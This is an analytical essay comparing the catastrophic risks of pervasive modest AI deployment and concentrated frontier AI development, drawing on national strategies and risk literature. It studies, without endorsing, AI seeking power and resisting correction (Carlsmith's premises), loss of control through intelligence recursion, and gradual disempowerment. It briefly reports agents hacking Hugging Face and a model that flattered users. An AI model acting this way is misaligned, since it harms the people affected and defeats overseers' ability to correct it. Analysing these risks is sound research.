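# Which is riskier: pervasive deployment of modest AI or concentrated frontier capability

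## Two national strategies and the risks being compared

Governments that want to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI) can pursue two broad strategies. One is pervasive deployment, which puts modest AI systems, narrow or moderately general, into as many sectors and public services as possible. The other is concentrated frontier capability, in which a few developers try to build the most capable general AI and control access to it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time.

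Commentators usually assign the first strategy to China and the second to the United States. Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, summed up the difference as China putting adoption ahead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The journalist VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, made the same distinction, writing that Chinese officials want widespread use that they can monitor and steer, while Americans want superior AI, faster. Either strategy could cause very large harms, and people who study those harms disagree about which is more dangerous.

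### Capability and breadth of use

The debate often conflates how capable and general AI systems are with how widely people use them. A country can change either without changing the other, so there are four combinations of high or low capability and wide or narrow use, and all four exist.

| | Used in few places | Used in many places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Modest systems** | AI that controls the plasma in experimental fusion reactors | Drones that fly themselves |
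| **Frontier models** | GPT-4 in late 2022, after OpenAI had trained it and before its release | Frontier language models on the desks of US federal staff |

According to Arcesati in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, the fusion work is under way in China. It is sophisticated but does one job in a handful of laboratories. Drones, by contrast, are extremely widespread, and the Chinese firm DJI alone has over 70% of the world market, according to VandeHei. The example of federal staff comes from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommends that agencies give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit.

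Pervasive deployment of modest AI is in the top right of this grid and concentrated frontier capability is in the bottom left, so comparing them changes both the capability of the systems and their number. If pervasive deployment proved more dangerous, we could not tell from that alone whether the cause was the systems' weakness or their number. An argument that frontier models are dangerous also does not establish how dangerous a million weaker ones are.

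The line between modest and frontier AI also moves, because "modest" is relative to the best current model, and that model keeps improving. The capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best model and appearing in cheap or downloadable ones, is short. VandeHei reports a consensus that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about half a year, but concedes that nobody has a fully reliable way to measure the gap. If that estimate is right, a system that counts as modest in 2030 could be well ahead of the frontier models of 2026.

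"Concentrated" can mean that few developers build the systems or that few people control them, and either can be true without the other. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may be one of very few able to build it, yet it gives up control of the model on release. Conversely, thousands of firms can build and install AI under the direction of one authority. China's premier, Li Qiang, has warned against AI becoming the "exclusive game" of a few countries or companies. His warning is about who develops AI and does not address who controls the systems once they are everywhere.

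### China: AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a directive to every province and ministry. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The measures include agricultural drones, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, emotional companionship, paperwork in government offices and early warning for public security.

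The State Council's directive became famous for two adoption-rate targets, above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is full entry into a "smart society" stage of development, with no percentage attached.

The rate covers less, and is defined more vaguely, than most reports suggest. In the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, it is the penetration rate of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools or machines, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Smart terminals, judging by a list elsewhere in the directive, include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), also includes the phrase 等应用, roughly "and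 other such applications", so the list of what the rate counts is open-ended.

Analysts at the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney found no guidance on how penetration will be measured. It could be a share of people, of firms or of devices sold, and the same percentage would mean something very different in each case. An earlier Chinese plan for 5G mobile networks was more exact. Its indicator table, *5G 应用发展主要指标*, defined personal adoption as 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a target of 40%, and industrial adoption as the share of large industrial firms using 5G in production and operations, with a target of 35%.

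*China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reads the target as applications across 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy, and VandeHei reads it as 90% of the economy. Both readings therefore go further than the text. The difference matters for risk because a country where nine in ten new phones contain an AI assistant has not necessarily put AI in charge of its hospitals or its power grid. Putting AI in charge of those would add far more to what safety researchers might call the accident surface area, the number and variety of places where an AI failure can cause harm.

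Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, supports this reading. The table of 20 main indicators in EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes no AI adoption rate. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which is to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%.

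The signal can still prompt a lot of activity. Singer describes how China carried out its "Internet Plus" policy a decade earlier. The central government announced what it wanted, local governments and private investors worked out the rest, and many projects failed while some succeeded. AI Plus again gives regions leeway to act according to their own conditions. The State Council also wants better systems for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. A separate clause on safety lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks and calls for monitoring, warning and emergency response, but it sets no test that a system must pass before a city or hospital installs it.

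The Five-Year Plan renews AI Plus and adds a little about the frontier. It includes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, research on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), a risk management system covering an AI system's whole life, and a phrase about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), its report on the draft plan, the state news agency Xinhua translated the same goal as artificial general intelligence. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out, and implies broad application more than a single breakthrough. The AI Plus directive itself never mentions AGI.

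The deployment drive still includes general-purpose models. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models across the sector, alongside specialised models for each industry. Using so few models in so many factories creates a risk of correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, a supplier or a network.

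### The United States: the Action Plan and the race to AGI

The White House published its Action Plan a month before AI Plus. The plan is based on the premise that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its measures for frontier AI include research into new paradigms that could make AI more capable, faster permits and federal land for data centres, and stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. The White House also admits that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

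Yet the White House's plan says America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and also lead in applying them. It identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations, especially in healthcare, as the bottleneck, and proposes a "try-first" culture across industry. It sets no national adoption target comparable to China's 90%. The White House also favours open-weight models for business, research and "geostrategic" reasons, but leaves the decision to release them to the developer. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* found that the two governments were converging on adoption, exports and open models. A later section examines how far either country fits its label.

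The case for concentrating on the frontier rests on a belief that circulated in Washington before this plan. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces it to three ideas that became popular among US officials after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that rivals could never close. People usually expect the lead to last because a sufficiently capable AI could speed up AI research itself, so that a gap of months would grow. According to Just Security, the Biden administration based much of its chip export policy on the presumption that AI could soon start improving itself this rapidly.

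Two 2024 essays spread the idea further. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied democracies scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer other states a share of the benefits in exchange for political change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, arguing that the survival of the free world was at stake.

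President Trump's officials have been divided on these questions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the notion of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's lead on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The Action Plan is closer to Sacks's view. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set standards and gain economic and military benefits, which is a claim about market share. If the race has no finish line, there is much less reason to cut off a rival's chips or stake everything on a few laboratories. If it does have one, coming second could look like a disaster to each side, and that fear is dangerous whether or not the belief behind it is true.

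### Accident, misuse and structure

That last danger fits badly into the older division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, above all with malicious aims. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and power, with no single faulty system or ill-intentioned user to blame.

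Their historical example is the railways of 1914. According to a prominent but contested account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped cause the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

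AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can make an existing situation more dangerous. For example, better tracking of missiles and submarines can make a state fear that its nuclear forces would not survive a first strike, which gives it reason to escalate early in a crisis. The war that follows need not involve AI. Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars at a time when the self-driving unit's future was in doubt.

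The Uber case is an accident with structural causes, so the three kinds of risk overlap and nobody can simply add them up. They also don't divide neatly between the two strategies. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) connects structural risk with the rapid integration of AI across industries, which suggests pervasive deployment, but a winner-take-all race between frontier developers is just as structural. The submarine tracker might be a narrow system controlled by a few militaries, a combination that neither national strategy represents.

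Harm can also be sudden or gradual, whichever of the other categories it falls into. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether this happens in an afternoon or over decades of growing dependence. Structural harm can also be sudden. In Chin's example, a small disruption in a highly optimised supply chain sets off feedback loops that quickly collapse the whole system.

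Chin's survey also shows a bias in the evidence. Frontier laboratories typically test for three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and sudden loss of control. They do not typically test for gradual loss of control. Chin also finds that risk management is less mature downstream of the frontier models, where other organisations put AI to use. The evidence will therefore include more measured hazards for frontier models than for mass deployment, even if the two are equally dangerous.

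### What a fair comparison must fix

The answer can change with the time horizon. Up to 2027, the risks of pervasive deployment are mostly the failures of systems much like today's. By 2035, the last date in AI Plus, slow effects on institutions will have had ten years to build up, and cheap models will probably have capabilities that only a few laboratories now possess. Frontier risk also depends on timing. Someone who expects AGI within three years will fill in the bottom row of the grid quite differently from someone who expects it in thirty.

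Studies also disagree about how much harm makes a catastrophe. Some count only deaths, such as more than a million. Chin's definition includes deaths in the millions, but also grave damage to political and social order around the world. Existential risk is the narrower class of catastrophes that would destroy humanity's long-term prospects. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove but killed few people, that would be a clear case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. It would not count as a catastrophe under a threshold of a million deaths, but it might rank as a very severe one under Chin's definition. Thresholds that apply to single events also leave out harms spread over many small incidents, such as errors that kill a few thousand people a year across many hospitals and roads. Choosing a high threshold of deaths per event therefore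 makes pervasive deployment look safer before any evidence is considered.

The two strategies also differ in who bears the risk. A faulty diagnostic tool in a county clinic hurts the people of that county. An engineered pathogen, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, can harm people in other countries, so a country that pursues frontier capability may impose risk on people who had no say in the matter. Pervasive deployment can also carry risk abroad, through trade. In September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to AI, came from Chinese firms, and the White House wants allies to build on American systems from the chips up. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens could reasonably prefer one strategy even if the other would be safer for the rest of the world.

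## The case that concentrated frontier capability is riskier

People who consider frontier AI more dangerous usually begin with how much harm a single system could do. They argue that the worst outcomes require abilities that only the strongest systems have. A faulty diagnostic tool can misread scans until the hospital switches it off, but even a thousand such tools could not design a pathogen or evade attempts to shut them down. A few developers will reach those abilities first, largely out of public view. One failure at that level could be irreversible, and competition leaves developers less time to find the fault beforehand.

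### From capability to catastrophe

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the link between capability and harm with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite limited expertise, its members killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI system that could guide a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and dispersing it would supply much of the expertise the cult lacked, and a pathogen, unlike sarin, spreads by itself.

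This danger is specific to frontier models only temporarily. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects an intermediate period in which only the most capable models help attackers much, after which widely available models will too. His paper is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If widely available models trail the frontier by about the half-year that VandeHei reported for Chinese models, that period will be short. The case for treating the frontier as special would then depend more on what the strongest systems might do on their own.

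The main worry is that AI could carry out AI research with no human involvement, a process Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The result might be superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

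Engineers normally learn to control a technology by building it, watching it fail and trying again. They can't do that with the later stages of a recursion, because a failed full-scale trial would be the disaster they were trying to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that there may be "only one chance" to get it right, and they consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards. They base this on argument rather than experiments, which by their account nobody could run safely.

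Outsiders will also struggle to tell how close anyone is to building a much stronger system. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her chapter of the RAND collection that meaningful progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Developers can keep a finished model out of public view for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A small group with sole control of such a system could also use it to seize power, even if the system never escaped their control.

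Brundage offers some evidence that rivalry already shortens checks. Frontier companies typically report that external testing of a new model lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Two years earlier, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. More practice at testing could explain some of the change, but Brundage doubts that it explains all of it, because companies still release models with problems they could easily have found. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it. That case suggests haste, but OpenAI could undo the mistake, so it is not evidence that failures at the frontier are irreversible.

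Brundage also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserve the right in their safety policies to relax their safeguards if competitors do. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face partly through luck.

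### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument about loss of control into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
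- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A chess program plans, but it has no strategic awareness in this sense. The worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner whose objectives differ from what its makers intended has a reason to acquire power and resist correction. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

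| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
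| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith revised his overall estimate to above 10%. By November 2025 he was more worried still, and in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it doesn't directly update the earlier figure.

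Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also recognized that adding premises tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. To check for this, he rebuilt the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. The total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because it leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. His estimate may also be biased upward, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it.

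### Which premises modest deployment would weaken

A strategy of modest deployment would affect the second premise most directly. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about it comes mainly from the possibility that specialised systems that don't collectively amount to an APS system could do most tasks. A country that runs its factories and clinics on such systems, and finds them good enough, has less reason to build anything stronger. But Carlsmith expects specialised systems to play a large role in the economy in any case. The premise would be false only if they were almost the only kind in use, and no single country can bring that about while others keep building stronger systems.

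Limits on capability help with the third and fourth premises too. Carlsmith thinks it may be fairly easy to remove most dangerous power-seeking if people control what a system can do and which situations it faces. Systems with narrow abilities or short time horizons would also do less damage when they failed, and their failures would serve as warnings, to which he gives considerable weight. After a frightening incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries. This process needs time, and Carlsmith names very rapid growth in frontier capability as one of the main ways it could fail.

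However, modest deployment could make the fifth premise more likely to be true. Carlsmith lists things that would help a power-seeking system, including automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and electrical grids, which it could control more easily than infrastructure that depends on human workers. A country that uses modest AI throughout its economy has built a lot of automated infrastructure, and a strong system developed elsewhere might take it over.

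A rough calculation shows how these effects could offset each other. If modest deployment halved the second probability, from 80% to 40%, the final figure would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. If the extra automation also raised the fifth probability from 40% to 60%, the final figure would rise to 3.9%, reversing half of the reduction. Both changes are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's estimates. The first and last premises would barely change, though less money for frontier research might delay what the first describes.

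### How a race could lead to war

Competition at the frontier could also cause a catastrophe before anyone builds a superintelligence. If one state seems close to building one, other states have to fear both that it will lose control of the system and that it will keep control and use the system to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, and that a bid for dominance invites sabotage.

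They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to strike first. A state would begin by spying on its rival's developers, then covertly corrupt training runs or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender could do little about this. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

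Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly against a proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, made by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Satellites would easily spot the project's facility, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect China would act before it was finished. This thinking has precedents. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

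Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless think MAIM could be stabilising, because a state that expects sabotage may not make the bid. They recommend that governments set out the steps of escalation in advance, place data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. Inspections matter for modest deployment because a country that wants AI only for its clinics and factories gives its rivals little reason to attack, provided they can tell what its data centres are doing.

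Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that checking one exposes the secrets of the other. In the same volume, Karl Mueller notes that a victim may be unable to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes retaliation a weak deterrent. He also lists hardening AI facilities as a way to discourage attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of hardening could provoke them. MAIM therefore depends on governments judging correctly when a rival's project has become intolerable, and a mistake could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

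It is less clear that AI could ever give one state the upper hand over a nuclear power. James Fearon argues in his chapter that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or find other means of delivery. A perfect defence against nuclear weapons is no more likely. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a rival is about to neutralise their deterrent, even though the fear is technically unfounded. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Brakel (2024) predicts more firmly that China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action to stop the United States from becoming a permanent hegemon.

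Brundage adds the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before people understand what is happening, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Systems well behind the frontier could do this if armed forces had handed fast decisions to them, so it is at least as much a danger of widespread military use as of concentrated frontier capability. Fearon's main worry, that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, also comes from capabilities spreading.

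Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states must guess at each other's abilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1962. A faster race would shorten that period if governments could observe its progress, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold. But Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. She also assumes that states will let each other see test results and the scale of training, and she concedes that an open state may be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival. A contest for permanent dominance gives both sides strong reasons for secrecy, so it is unlikely to produce the kind of race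 she considers safe.

### A race mainly among American companies

All of this assumes that two states are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke disputed that in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, that its leaders had not made it a national priority, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

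There is some evidence that China is racing to develop AGI. Brakel, who also favours cooperation, mentions a state-backed Chinese AGI programme whose director opposes restraint, and the Five-Year Plan includes a phrase about general AI. But one programme and a phrase don't amount to a national race. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are broadly right that there isn't one, much of the pressure to hurry comes from companies under a single government, which could slow all of them at once without a treaty. War could still be a danger, because China could fear an American monopoly without trying to build one of its own.

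The dispute over whether AI companies can restrain themselves became more public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about catastrophe. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff members who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

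A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter asking safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. Bengio also rejects the claim that "we must get there first", whether it means that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China or that one American company must get there first because it alone would deploy the technology morally. In his judgement, neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build such systems safely.

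He grants that there are good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit lab he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He does not resolve in the letter what would happen to the companies' models if the people most worried about safety all took his advice.

### Careful leaders, stronger defences and doubtful premises

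Many who stay believe that somebody will build these systems anyway, and that a careful developer at the frontier is safer than many careless ones. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly for this reason. He considers the company net positive in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like. A frontier developer can study the most capable models directly, publish evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and strengthen calls for regulation.

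Concentration may also make oversight easier. Brundage, though alarmed, points out that frontier training needs enormous computing power and that few companies make the chips. Inspectors could track the hardware, and governments could agree on security standards for the five to ten most capable projects. It would be much harder to inspect thousands of firms that each adapt a cheap model to their own purposes.

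But a leader is safer only if it is willing to give up some of its lead. Companies sometimes hold back. OpenAI scrapped its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026, and Transformer, which published Bengio's letter, called this a good decision that should not have been the company's to make. Carlsmith himself is wary of relying on Anthropic to act well when doing so would badly hurt its business, and he thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that others would do it otherwise. That justification is weaker if the others are mostly American companies that the US government could restrain together. A careful leader also has to prevent theft of its models, which would help less careful rivals catch up. Brundage cites RAND research which found that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated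 state hackers.

Supporters of frontier development can also reply that strong models help protect people. A system that finds a flaw in software can also help fix it, and a developer that controls access can let defenders use it first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for software that is updated often, such as the Chrome browser, but not for power grids and water systems. Operators of those systems can leave known flaws open for years because they cannot stop the machinery or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Vaccines and treatments also take longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. A head start of about half a year would therefore help protect browsers but do little for water systems. It would help more if governments used it to work on slow defences, such as replacing old control software.

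The last reply is that the premises are too uncertain to support such a frightening conclusion. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is wide, but even 1% is high by the standards of earlier scientists. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of that. A 1% chance is more than 3,000 times greater, although Compton's limit applied to one test and Carlsmith's estimate covers half a century of AI development worldwide. The range is therefore enough to justify expensive precautions at the frontier, but it is too wide to show that the frontier is riskier than mass deployment, unless the risk from mass deployment turns out to be very small.

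## The case that pervasive deployment of modest systems is riskier

People who worry more about mass deployment think a society can lose control of its future without building a very capable AI. Each system does a little damage or takes over a decision people used to make, and no single change seems serious enough to stop. Doctors who rely on a diagnostic tool get less practice at reading scans. A welfare office installs software whose decisions its clerks can't check. Fabricated videos make voters a little less willing to believe real ones. None of these is a catastrophe, and most are less visible than a robotaxi crash. They worry that by the time the combined harm is obvious, people will depend on the systems too much to remove them.

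Dependence also weakens developers' pre-release tests. A developer can check that no single answer from an advice system could do much harm. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that the answers influence how much users trust the system, so a bad answer can do more harm later, once people have stopped second-guessing it. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability "is not intelligence; it is persistence", which a modest system has when someone consults it every day.

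### Decisive and accumulative risk

Researchers usually picture an existential catastrophe as one event. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly excludes combinations of events that are bad only in sum. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the single-event view the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

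Kasirzadeh takes her chain of causes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The chain starts with a local disturbance, such as a bug in one model. The effects spread through connections between systems, much as one power station's failure can spread through a grid. They then grow because one system builds on another's errors or the disturbance feeds back on itself. For example, a government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance and then more surveillance. Each round leaves less capacity to recover, until a small shock is enough to tip the whole system into a different state.

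A superintelligence would reach every important part of society at once and use what it gained to gain more. In the accumulative version, each AI system affects only some parts of the economy, politics or the armed forces, and most of the harm comes from how these effects combine. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere. Fabricated media have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals control networks of hijacked devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of news can't cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts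 grow into wars while governments are absorbed in their own crises.

The scenario explains the mechanism well, but Kasirzadeh attaches no probability to it, and parts of it are not modest. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario also has small laboratories using AI to make deadlier pathogens. It is hard to tell how much of the final collapse came from years of erosion and how much from the attack.

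Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence, though, because vaccines also spread through those connections and most economies recovered. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She thinks regulators could monitor each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to look for risks to the whole banking system, but she accepts that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations.

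*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more sceptical. It criticises a group of accounts, including Kasirzadeh's, that combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence, and calls their forecasts "rather unlikely". Uninterrupted progress is certainly hard to reconcile with collapse, because AI companies need paying customers, reliable electricity and chips from a long international supply chain. A society that was falling apart would probably stop improving its AI. That might cut the process short, but it would not restore what people had already lost.

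### Losing influence without a collapse

Society could also keep functioning but stop serving people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen as AI improves and spreads, without a sudden jump in capability or any AI system trying to seize power. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version as a position paper, and "gradual disempowerment" has since become a common term in debates about AI safety.

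Kulveit and colleagues start with why large institutions serve human interests at all. People control them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function, which gives people influence that no law grants them. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a document or stall. If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence disappears, and voting and buying may not be enough to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues trace this process in the economy, culture and the state.

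People get most of their economic influence from wages, which let them decide what companies produce. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so competition pushes both to do it even if neither owner wants to. As wages shrink, ordinary people direct a smaller share of production. More of the economy then serves companies, governments and perhaps AI systems that buy from each other.

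Culture has had a different safeguard, which is that customs and beliefs need living people to pass them on. A culture that left its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out. If AI did the work and produced most of what people read and watch, beliefs that harm people could survive and spread.

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators, which has given even undemocratic rulers some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, whose governments live on income from resources such as oil and can often ignore their citizens. If AI also did the work of police and censors, the state would need its citizens' cooperation even less.

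Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Companies that have grown rich on AI can pay for lobbying, AI-written media can persuade people to hand over more decisions, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals can remove the rules that slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to stop this, because the designers face the same competition. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

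*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year later by one of the co-authors, says that part of this disempowerment "can happen even with stupid AI". Organisations already replace judgement with metrics and fixed procedures, such as customer service scripts, because these are cheap and reliable. They then neglect whatever the metrics leave out. Modest AI makes it easier to extend this kind of management to clinics, schools and welfare offices.

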